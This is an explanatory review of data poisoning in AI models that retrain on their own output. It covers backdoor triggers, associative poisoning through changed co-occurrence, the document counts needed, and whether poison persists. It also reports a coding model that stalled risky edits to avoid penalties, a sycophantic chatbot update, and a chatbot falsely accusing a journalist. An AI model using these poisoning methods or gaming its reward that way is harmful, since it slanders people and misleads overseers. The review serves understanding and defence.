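# Data poisoning in models that retrain on their own output, and the harmful associations it can plant

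## What a self-retraining model is and what it means to poison one

Self-retraining means training an AI model on text or images that the model itself, or an earlier version of it, produced. Training examples that come from a model, instead of from people or records of the world, are called synthetic data. Developers use them partly because human writing is running short. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, claimed that AI training had used up the sum of human knowledge the year before, and he compared training on synthetic data to a model writing an essay and then grading it. Output from real use also appeals to developers because it comes with users' reactions.

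Retraining a model on its own output also creates a security problem. A model's errors can pass to its successor through the training data, and an attacker may have planted them. Such an error can be a harmful association, which is a learned tendency to link two things, such as a politician and corruption or a vaccine and injury, more strongly than the facts warrant and in a way that harms someone.

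### One loop, step by step

A self-retraining loop repeatedly trains a model on its own output. For example, a company might run a public chatbot for a month, collect user ratings of its answers, and fine-tune the chatbot on the best-rated ones. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. The company then releases the new version and repeats the process every month. Each version is one generation, and generation 0 is the version the company trained before using any of the chatbot's own answers.

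The loop begins with seed data, which is the web pages, books and human-written sample answers that generation 0 learned from. The chatbot then produces answers. The next step is curation, which means choosing which answers to keep as training data. Users do this in the example, but staff or another model can too. Retraining then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers like the kept ones become more likely. The retrained model produces the next round of answers.

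An attacker can poison the seed data by planting documents, such as web pages about a bribe that never took place, where the company's crawler will collect them. Someone with enough accounts can also corrupt the curation step by voting up answers that mention the bribe. Developers call a model that writes training data a teacher and the model that learns from it a student. In a self-retraining loop, teacher and student are successive generations of the model. If the company uses a teacher from outside, that teacher's answers may already be poisoned because an attacker compromised it before the loop began.

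Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, put the loop into one equation. Write $p_t$ for the distribution of outputs of generation $t$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of real data. The next generation is then

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p(x)] + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}[\log p(\hat{x})]$$

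where $\hat{x}$ is an output that a user picked from several samples of $p_t$. Training looks for the model that gives the highest probability to real data and to picked outputs together, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At $\lambda = 0$ the company uses real data only, at $\lambda = 1$ it uses equal parts, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit the model learns from nothing except its own output. The entry points all have a place in the formula. Planted documents change $p_{\text{data}}$, a compromised teacher changes $p_t$, and dishonest ratings change which $\hat{x}$ survive.

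The way training data is selected can ruin a model even when nobody attacks it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a 0.6-billion-parameter language model do errands in a simulated online shop by day and fine-tuned it each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge used the true outcome, the model's score on tasks it had never practised rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. In five year-long runs, the self-judging model also read the user's comments, and its score ended at an average of 5.

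In another experiment, a separate model judged the shopping model's attempts by reading the reactions of simulated users, some of whom politely thanked it even when it failed. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, when the judge had mistaken one to three of these thank-yous for success. The collapsed models had mostly stopped buying anything. These measurements cover many rounds of retraining, which is rare in this field, but the model was tiny and learned from only a handful of examples a night, whereas a company with millions of ratings would dilute three bad ones.

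### The forms developers use

In the chatbot example, the company keeps training the same model. A developer can instead go back to an older base model, or start from scratch, and train a new model on its predecessor's output. This choice probably affects how long the poison lasts. Continued fine-tuning keeps the existing weights, so a planted association stays until later training overwrites it, whereas a new model can pick it up only from the training data. A developer can also create a loop by accident if it crawls the web for training text and picks up pages that an earlier version of its model wrote.

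The best-documented commercial case, which is close to the running example, is the model behind the AI characters that Meta's users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of it. For each version, the developers sampled recent conversations and had a model write several candidate replies to each. A reward model, which predicts which reply people will prefer, scored the candidates, and the top reply became a training example if its score passed a threshold. Some candidates came from a larger model that Meta never deployed. Meta trained each version from the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, so output carries over from one version to the next but weights do not. Meta also relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences and less on users' reactions, which it found noisy, so a dishonest voter presumably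 has less influence than in the chatbot example.

Other companies keep training the version they already have. The customer-support project in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) retrained its models from the previous saved version on a mix of old and new annotations. According to *DiMA* (2025), the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi continually fine-tunes its assistant on stored conversations with users and on simulated ones, using a GPT-based check to remove simulated conversations that are unfaithful or poor. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is less specific. It mentions fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" but doesn't give the proportions.

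According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, Musk planned to have xAI's model Grok rewrite its own training corpus, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain Grok on the result. He also asked X users to submit "divisive facts" for the training round. Although this was only a plan, it shows how a developer's own request for training data can let planted documents into a retraining loop.

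There is little evidence for the accidental form. Wei and Zhang say that synthetic data on the internet will inevitably end up in the training data of later models, which is plausible, but they do not measure it.

### Whether anyone retrains without human review

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs the fastest of the commercial loops. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated post on the company's site by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. Reinforcement learning then makes well-rewarded outputs more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The model therefore learns from its own output here too, although nobody assembles a set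 of best answers. Finally, Cursor runs automated tests on the new version and deploys it if they show no significant regression.

Cursor first used the method on Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor. The company needs an hour and a half to two hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step.

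Jackson and colleagues don't mention anyone who approves a new version of Composer before release. They don't rule it out either, and staff do monitor the loop from outside. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Staff noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Composer is therefore the best candidate for a deployed model that retrains without human review, but Cursor's post does not prove that it does. A safer conclusion is that nobody reads more than a small fraction of the data, since staff could not read billions of tokens in five hours.

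Elsewhere, people check new versions before release. Meta releases a version only after automated evaluation and a review by red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, as Nie and colleagues explain. OpenAI has experts talk to each new model before launch. Such reviews can still fail. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company launched it because trial users liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. No attacker was involved, but honest ratings may have helped shift a widely used model in a direction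 its developer did not want.

### Poisoning, backdoors and two ways to count

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One test case in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is poisoning that makes a model comment on Donald Trump only in positive terms. Other attackers want to make the model worse in general. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of attacks, from those that lower overall performance to backdoors.

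A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about a vaccine correctly, but warn of an injury that nobody has suffered when a question includes one odd phrase. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because they do not contain the phrase.

Researchers measure how well an attack works on the model itself by the attack success rate, which is the share of test questions on which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker intended. If a tester asks the chatbot 200 questions about the politician and 150 answers bring up the invented bribe, the rate is 75%. The infection rate is the share of model-generated training examples that contain the planted content. If the bribe turns up in 10 of the 10,000 answers the company keeps for retraining, the infection rate is 0.1%.

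A poisoning attack can have a high success rate and an infection rate close to zero. Liang and colleagues poisoned models with existing methods, saw high attack success rates, and then had the models generate synthetic data by answering ordinary questions. The infection rate stayed below 0.1%. They attribute this to how rarely the questions touched the subject of the poison, which was at most 0.24% of the time across four comparisons with common training sets. A model seldom mentions the politician unless someone asks about him. The experiment tested only ordinary attacks over a single round, from teacher to student. The same researchers later designed an attack that does spread. They also assumed that the attacker has no influence over the questions, which isn't guaranteed for a public chatbot. Even without an attacker, the share of questions about a politician will rise before an election.

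### Model collapse, which needs no attacker

Repeated training on model output can also degrade a model even without poisoning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance that occurs as developers train successive generations on increasing amounts of synthetic data. The output also becomes less varied, because rare facts can drop out by chance. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 mentions a rare fact and that the next generation learns from 1,000 randomly drawn answers. The chance that none of them contains the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that trains only on its own output cannot recover the fact.

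Unlike collapse, poisoning involves an attacker and a target. Collapse makes a chatbot worse at many things but doesn't necessarily lead to slander, while a poisoned chatbot may be excellent at everything except questions about one politician. A company that tracks only general quality from month to month would therefore have a fair chance of noticing collapse but would probably miss poisoning.

Researchers have sometimes used the word "poisoning" for damage that no attacker caused. In an early and much-cited image experiment, *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) called such damage "self-poisoning". They had the image generator Stable Diffusion produce 900 faces, 30 for each of 30 demographic groups, and retrained it on them. The retrained model then produced the next 900 faces, and so on for five rounds. In parallel runs they mixed in real photographs,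 with the model's own faces making up as little as 3.3% of the training images. Quality rose slightly after the first round, but by the fifth every mixture had led to badly distorted faces. A model retrained on real photographs alone showed no damage.

Removing the worst faces before each round of retraining did not slow the decline, and neither did correcting their colours. Distortions also spread to pictures of other subjects, such as a dog walker among sunflowers. Five more rounds of retraining on real photographs only partly repaired the model, and some faces still had the old flaws. Bohacek and Farid left the cause as an open question.

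*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) later compared two policies over several generations. Across a range of model sizes and architectures, models tended towards collapse when each generation's output replaced the real data, but avoided it when the output was added to the real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) showed mathematically that this accumulation can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely despite it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can halt a model's progress in generalising. A halt is milder than the decay that Bohacek and Farid saw, so this result is compatible with accumulation preventing collapse.

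For the company with the chatbot, keeping the original human-written data in every month's training set is therefore a sensible precaution against collapse, but a weaker one against an attacker. Wei and Zhang's analysis suggests that when dishonest users favour what honest users dislike, adding real data is not enough to keep the retraining loop in line with what honest users want.

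## What a harmful association is and how it is measured

An attacker who wants people to connect a politician with bribery can make a false statement, such as writing that he took a bribe when he did not. The attacker can also keep to the facts but use a slanted tone, calling him evasive and his explanations feeble. A third method is to assemble a collection of accurate, fair articles in which the politician's name appears mostly in those about bribery. This changes the rate of co-occurrence, which is how often two things appear in the same document.

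False statements, slanted tone and changed rates of co-occurrence can all plant a harmful association, but they are detected differently. A fact-checker can find a false statement by reading one sentence, and a careful reader can spot a slanted tone in one article. A changed rate of co-occurrence is a property of the whole collection, so nobody can find it by reading a single sentence or article. The invented bribe in the chatbot example is a false statement. The poisoned model in one of Liang and colleagues' test cases, which commented on Donald Trump only in positive terms, is an example of slanted tone.

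### A corpus of accurate articles

Suppose a newspaper has printed 1,000 articles about a politician who sits on a parliamentary justice committee, and 80 of them concern crime. An attacker takes 76 of the crime articles and 4 of the others and publishes them as a free dataset for training language models. Every article is true and neutral in tone. Crime is the subject of 8% of the newspaper's articles about the politician but 95% of those in the dataset.

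Data poisoning is defined by its purpose, so this counts as poisoning if the attacker chose the articles to change what a model says about the politician, even if the articles are true. A criminologist who collected the same 80 articles for research would not have poisoned anything, so the dataset alone is not enough to determine whether there was an attack.

Whether a harmful association follows depends on the trained model's answers. The model might bring up crime whenever someone asks about a particular politician, so that every sentence is true but the overall picture is misleading. It might also go further and call him a criminal, which would be false even though the statements it learned from were true.

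Something like the second outcome happened to Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on trials for years. When he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, it falsely described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on the widowed, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that the descriptions fitted defendants in cases Bernklau had covered. There was no sign of an attacker. The case shows that a chatbot can turn accurate reports into a false accusation, but it is weak evidence about training data. Copilot also searches the web, so it may have confused people in articles it had just looked up instead of repeating an association it learned in training.

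A strong association can be harmless when it reflects the facts. A good model should connect a minister with corruption if a court has convicted him of taking bribes, and a justice minister's name will appear near mentions of crime in any representative archive. The measures described below give the strength of an association, but deciding whether it is stronger than the facts warrant requires comparing it with an outside reference, such as court records or a representative archive.

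### What language models learn from co-occurrence

There is good evidence that language models learn which words appear together as well as what a text asserts, so even the accurate articles could do harm. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) used causal inference, without retraining any model, to study where a model's seemingly factual answers come from. It found evidence that models use shortcuts, such as naming whatever appears most often with the subject of the question.

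*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) similarly found in fine-tuning experiments that models learning new facts from ordinary narrative text tended to learn co-occurrence statistics instead of the factual relation. These statistics were enough to answer simple questions but not to reason with the fact in new ways. The two kinds of learning also took place in different layers of the model. A model could therefore link a politician to bribery in a quick answer without having learned any claim about what he did.

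More direct evidence comes from changing the training data and training again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with two sizes of OLMo 2, a language model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They reran short stretches of its early training with some documents replaced. To make the model learn certain facts earlier, they swapped in documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". These made up 1.3% to 9.9% of the documents in a stretch, and the model's accuracy on those facts rose.

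Removing such documents lowered the model's accuracy, but it still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer. To remove the learning completely, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either half of the fact, which was 17% to 44% of the data. They suggest that the model may have learned the rest from earlier training data or chains of related documents. Deleting the documents that pair the politician with corruption may therefore not be enough to remove a planted association.

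Nadkarni and colleagues also tested an association that could do harm. The models more accurately identified whom a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype of a profession. The researchers swapped the pronouns in training documents that mentioned the professions, including pronouns that did not refer to the person doing the job. This narrowed the accuracy gap in both model sizes, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. Changing which words occurred together therefore altered a text model's behaviour, though in a benign direction. The experiment used a single round of retraining on an early part of training, with no attacker and no self-retraining loop.

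### Associative poisoning

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) defines an attack that changes how often two chosen features of the data appear together, without changing how often each appears overall (its marginal frequency). The attacker must know the dataset and be able to change it, but needs no access to the model or its training. The backdoor attacks on image generators reviewed in the paper required control over training.

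Two yes-or-no features divide the data into four groups. Let $a$ be the share of documents with neither feature, $b$ the share with only the second, $c$ the share with only the first and $d$ the share with both. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ changes these shares as follows.

| | Corruption not mentioned | Corruption mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician not named | $a+\varepsilon$ | $b-\varepsilon$ | $a+b$ |
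| Politician named | $c-\varepsilon$ | $d+\varepsilon$ | $c+d$ |
| Total | $a+c$ | $b+d$ | 1 |

Each row and each column contains one $+\varepsilon$ and one $-\varepsilon$, so the row and column totals stay the same. Someone who counts only how many documents name the politician, or how many mention corruption, will see no change. A positive $\varepsilon$ makes the two features occur together more often, while a negative one makes them occur together less often, which could help a politician who was convicted. No group can have a negative count, so $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the smaller of $b$ and $c$.

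Mohus and colleagues measure the strength of the link in two ways. Mutual information (MI) compares each group's share with the share it would have if the features were independent, which is its row total times its column total. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the products of the table's two diagonals. Before the attack they are

$$\mathrm{MI}=a\ln\frac{a}{(a+b)(a+c)}+b\ln\frac{b}{(a+b)(b+d)}+c\ln\frac{c}{(c+d)(a+c)}+d\ln\frac{d}{(c+d)(b+d)}$$

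$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a document has one feature reduces uncertainty about whether it has the other. It is zero when the features are independent and positive otherwise, whether they occur together more or less often than by chance. The Matthews correlation also has a sign, which gives the direction of the association. It is −1 when every document has exactly one of the features, 0 when they are independent, and 1 when every document has both or neither.

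The effect of the attack on the correlation follows from a line of algebra. The numerator was $ad-bc$ and becomes

$$(a+\varepsilon)(d+\varepsilon)-(b-\varepsilon)(c-\varepsilon)=ad-bc+\varepsilon(a+b+c+d)=ad-bc+\varepsilon$$

because the four shares add up to 1. The denominator contains only totals, which have not changed. The correlation therefore rises in a straight line with $\varepsilon$. Choosing $\varepsilon=bc-ad$ brings it to exactly zero, which erases whatever link was there before. If the features were independent at the start, mutual information grows with the size of the shift in either direction.

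### An example with 1,000 documents

Of 1,000 documents, 200 name a politician, 200 mention corruption and 40 do both. Corruption appears in one in five of all the documents and in one in five of those that name the politician, so the two are independent. An attacker then makes a shift of $\varepsilon=0.05$ by replacing 50 documents that name the politician without mentioning corruption with 50 that do both, and 50 that mention corruption without naming the politician with 50 that do neither.

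| | Corruption not mentioned | Corruption mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician not named | 640 → 690 | 160 → 110 | 800 |
| Politician named | 160 → 110 | 40 → 90 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The collection still has 200 documents about the politician and 200 about corruption, but the share of documents about the politician that mention corruption has risen from 20% to 45%. The correlation has risen from 0 to $0.05/0.16\approx0.31$, and mutual information from 0 to about 0.04. The attacker had to replace 100 documents, or 10% of the collection. In general, the attack replaces a share $2|\varepsilon|$ of the collection.

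The new documents need not contain any false sentences. If the attacker can find 50 accurate articles that mention both the politician and corruption, and 50 that mention neither, together they form a balanced version of the corpus of accurate articles. The cruder selection described earlier raised the marginal frequency of crime, so a simple count could have shown that something was wrong.

The correlation can be misleading when one subject is much rarer than the other. For example, a set of a million documents might include 200 that name the politician and 20,000 that mention corruption. If the two were independent, about 4 documents would do both. An attacker who replaces 392 documents can make all 200 that name the politician mention corruption, without changing either total. The share of documents naming the politician that also mention corruption then rises from 2% to 100%, but the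 correlation reaches only about 0.10, because most documents that mention corruption are still about other people. Anyone who asks the resulting model about the politician will care about this share, so for rare names it is the better number to report, along with the share expected if there were no link.

### The tests on image generators

Mohus and colleagues tried the attack on two image generators. Diffusion StyleGAN, or D-GAN, is trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. DDPM-IP is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. The training images were celebrity faces from CelebA and food images from Recipe1M, all shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For each setting, the researchers trained ten models on clean data and ten on poisoned data, with different random seeds.

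The attack swapped pictures instead of editing them, for example by replacing a picture that had one of the two features with one that had both. For high cheekbones and being male, the largest possible attack replaced 70,170 of the 121,599 training pictures, or 58%. Classifiers then labelled the features in the generated images, since there were too many to label by hand. The table gives the average correlation in the output of the clean and the poisoned models.

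| Pair of features | Generator | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly open mouth and lipstick | D-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones and male | D-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Slightly open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil and eggs | D-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract and baking soda | D-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

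The correlation moved in the intended direction in all six cases, and each change was statistically significant, but the sizes varied widely. Olive oil and eggs were still negatively correlated after the attack, only slightly less than before. Their mutual information fell from 0.010 to 0.007 because the pair had moved closer to independence. There is no result for DDPM-IP on Recipe1M because its training was unstable.

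Most attackers can't replace more than half of a dataset, so the researchers also varied the share that the attacker controlled, in steps of 5%. They tested only one combination this way, the open mouth and lipstick on D-GAN, which had shown a strong effect. The difference from clean models was significant from 10% upwards and grew with the attacker's share, but at 5% it could have been due to chance.

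An attacker may need less than 10% of the training data if the targeted features are rare. In the face experiments, high cheekbones appear in 45% of the training pictures and men in 42%, so changing how often they appear together requires replacing many pictures. The politician in the million-document example appears in only 0.02% of the documents, and the strongest possible attack replaced 0.04%. The face experiments cannot show whether a language model would learn the link from so few documents.

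### Features measured on a scale

Mohus and colleagues also attacked continuous features, namely the average amounts of red, green and blue in a picture of a face. An attacker can always raise the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two such features by swapping values between a suitable pair of samples. But no rule based only on those two samples can guarantee that mutual information also rises, because mutual information depends on the rest of the data too.

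Of six attacks on D-GAN, only the one meant to weaken the link between red and green had a significant effect at the usual 5% level. Of three later attacks on DDPM-IP, the two meant to weaken a link succeeded, but the one meant to strengthen the link between green and blue significantly weakened it. That attack also raised the average amounts of green and blue, which a developer could in principle notice. Colours in the photographs were already strongly correlated, so there was little room to strengthen the links. For now, the evidence for associative poisoning rests on yes-or-no features.

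### How well the attack stays hidden

Mohus and colleagues say their attack is harder to notice than one that changes a dataset's size or the frequency of a single feature, because a defender has to check pairs of features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. A computer can check that many, but the defender first needs labels for every feature, including ones nobody thought to label. The researchers propose screening for unusually strong associations between pairs but did not test how well this works.

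In the six cases above, none of the yes-or-no features changed significantly in frequency in the generated images, but the test was not very sensitive. Among the 20 D-GAN models for high cheekbones and being male, the share of faces that the classifier labelled as having high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, with a median of about 21%, compared with 45% in the training data. When models trained in the same way differ this much, comparing ten models with ten others can reveal only a large shift. The attack provably preserves marginal frequencies in the training set, but these generators did not reproduce them well even without an attack.

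The researchers also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score that compares generated images with training images, where lower is better. They describe the results for clean and poisoned models as nearly identical, but the difference was statistically significant in three of the six cases. The poisoned models' quality was worse for both pairs of facial features on D-GAN and better for vanilla and baking soda. The researchers argue that small differences would not raise suspicion, because a real developer would have no clean version of the model for comparison. This is convincing for a model trained once. In a self-retraining loop, a developer can compare the model with the previous generation, although that one may be poisoned too.

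The swapping method may be easier to detect, because the researchers probably inserted the same pictures several times. The replacement pictures came from a test set of about 40,500, a third the size of the training set. If the test set resembled the training set, about 5,300 of its pictures showed men with high cheekbones, but the full attack needed 35,085. Using each picture once would have left the correlation in the training set slightly below zero, far from the 0.44 in D-GAN's output. Developers commonly remove duplicates before training, which would undo much of this version of the attack. An attacker with a larger supply of pictures would not need to repeat them.

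### How much of the association survives one round

The generators reproduced the planted association only in part. For high cheekbones and being male, the four groups in the clean training set were $a=0.26$, $b=0.29$, $c=0.32$ and $d=0.13$. The full attack shifts them by 0.29, to 0.55, 0, 0.03 and 0.42. No man without high cheekbones remains, and the correlation in the training set is

$$\frac{0.55\times0.42-0\times0.03}{\sqrt{0.55\times0.45\times0.58\times0.42}}\approx0.94$$

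In the generated images it was 0.44 for D-GAN and 0.16 for DDPM-IP.

Mohus and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. Training rewards these generators more for realistic pictures than for reproducing the statistical relationships between features. The classifiers also make mistakes, which weaken the measured correlation, so the true drop is probably smaller than the measured one.

The clean models also lost much of the natural correlation, which was about −0.25 in the real photographs, −0.135 in D-GAN's output and −0.063 in DDPM-IP's. D-GAN kept 54% of the natural correlation and 47% of the planted one, while DDPM-IP kept 25% and 17%. So the generators seem to weaken associations in general, planted ones only slightly more than natural ones.

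All these measurements cover one round, from poisoned training data to a model's output. Nobody retrained a model on the generated images, so whether the association persists over generations is untested. If each D-GAN learned only from its predecessor's images and always kept 47% of the correlation, it would fall from 0.94 to 0.44, then to 0.21 and 0.10. The actual correlations could differ, because curation could strengthen or weaken the association at every step. Mixing in the original data, which helps against model collapse, could preserve the association if the attacker poisoned that data, because every generation would train on it again.

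The results for images may also not apply to text. Mohus and colleagues suggest that language systems are vulnerable too, but leave text generation to future work. Experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues make it plausible that a language model would absorb the changed co-occurrence, but passing it on is harder. The image generators tested worked from random noise without a prompt, so every picture was a sample of what they had learned and could show both features. A chatbot, however, mentions the politician mainly when someone asks about him, and associative poisoning does not make his name more frequent in the training data. The infection rate in its answers to ordinary questions could therefore stay as low as in Liang and colleagues' tests of other attacks.

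## From planted documents to the model's own output

A false claim on a web page can circulate in a self-retraining loop only if generation 0 learns it, retains it through later training on clean data, and repeats it in answers that the developer keeps to train the next generation. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, with different models and planted behaviours. Nobody appears to have followed a claim like the invented bribe from a web page to a later generation.

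### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to write more documents for every larger model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.

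The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

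The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250 or 500. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

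Two other planted behaviours followed the same pattern. One was a switch from English to German after the trigger, in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers planted the other, compliance with harmful requests, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo during fine-tuning. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

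None of these experiments planted a claim about a person, so they don't show that 250 web pages about a bribe would make a model say that a politician took one. Gibberish is easy to teach because the same response fits every input and the clean data contains nothing about the trigger phrase that could contradict it. A claim about a bribe has to come up in answers to many differently worded questions, and it may have to compete with thousands of genuine articles about the politician. Planting it might therefore take fewer pages for an obscure councillor than for a president. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

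The closest experiment on planting beliefs used far more poison. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) made models favor one brand over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or make false comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is about 240 times as much text as the 250 gibberish documents contained. That total covered 100 comparisons, however, and the researchers didn't look for the smallest amount that would plant a belief. The number of documents needed to plant one false claim about one person is still unknown.

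Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison even 0.1% of the training text. They cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia when it is copied for training, which would be up to 0.27% of the text in the open training set they used. But this would take a vast number of edits, whereas one person could write 250 pages in a few weeks.

### Who might plant them

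Zhang and colleagues mention that companies might poison training data to make chatbots recommend their products, and that other people might do it to shift public opinion with misinformation. Publishers might also do it to make a model fail when it processes text they haven't licensed.

In 2026, activists began openly calling for people to corrupt training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project, started in early January, that gives website owners links to poisoned data. The owners can hide these links in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. On the project's website, its members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major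 US AI companies.

A Reddit community called r/poison also started in January. By August it had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage from such campaigns.

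These campaigns are good evidence that people want to poison models, but not that they have succeeded. Poison Fountain's data is code with logic errors and other bugs, so it would make a model worse at programming rather than teach it to slander anyone. Landymore notes that AI companies may be able to filter the data out. The rabies claim is closer to a harmful association, but like Copilot's accusations against Bernklau, it may have come from pages found in a search rather than from training. The same posts could still become planted documents if a developer later trains on Reddit. If a few hundred documents are enough for some attacks, a community of this size could easily write them.

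### What survives later clean training

A model that has learned from web text goes through post-training before the public uses it. Developers fine-tune it on sample answers, then usually train it on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the one people preferred. They choose this data more carefully than web pages, and it's harder for an outsider to poison. Post-training might therefore remove whatever the attacker planted earlier.

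To find out, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on poisoned text and then put them through both stages of clean post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their post-training also included reinforcement learning and turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Both teams poisoned 0.1% of the text in their main experiments. The table combines their results with those of the German-switching test.

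| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Effect of clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Lasted, in up to 100% of tests |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Lasted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Not measurable afterwards |
| Preferring a brand or a false fact | No | Lasted |
| Switching from English to German | Yes | Weakened slowly |
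| Running an attacker's command | Yes | Lasted, more strongly in larger models |

The brand preferences and false facts come closest to a harmful association, partly because they need no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the slanted answer. Even after post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than unpoisoned models did on questions that were not in the training data. For example, the largest model generated a reply to a user that falsely described Texas as slightly smaller than California.

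Zhang and colleagues counted the poisoning as successful when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer, which doesn't guarantee that it would write either one unprompted. They also had only 40 training questions for each of the 100 comparisons, or 4,000 short conversations, so they must have repeated each conversation hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens. Developers who remove duplicates would probably have deleted most of that poison.

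Post-training did remove the backdoor for harmful requests, perhaps because safety training teaches the model to refuse them. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models weren't capable enough to learn this backdoor properly, since the trigger often produced incoherent text. If the first explanation is right, clean training mainly removes what it contradicts. Sample answers about cooking, homework and programming don't contradict the bribery claim about the politician, because they are about other subjects. The claim rarely turns up in ordinary answers for the same reason, so it could survive training on them. This is an inference, as no one has tested it on a claim about a person.

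The evidence on persistence is mixed. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training. In the German-switching test, they trained the poisoned model for at least 1,700 further steps on clean web text, and the attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training. They declined to generalize from only three such runs.

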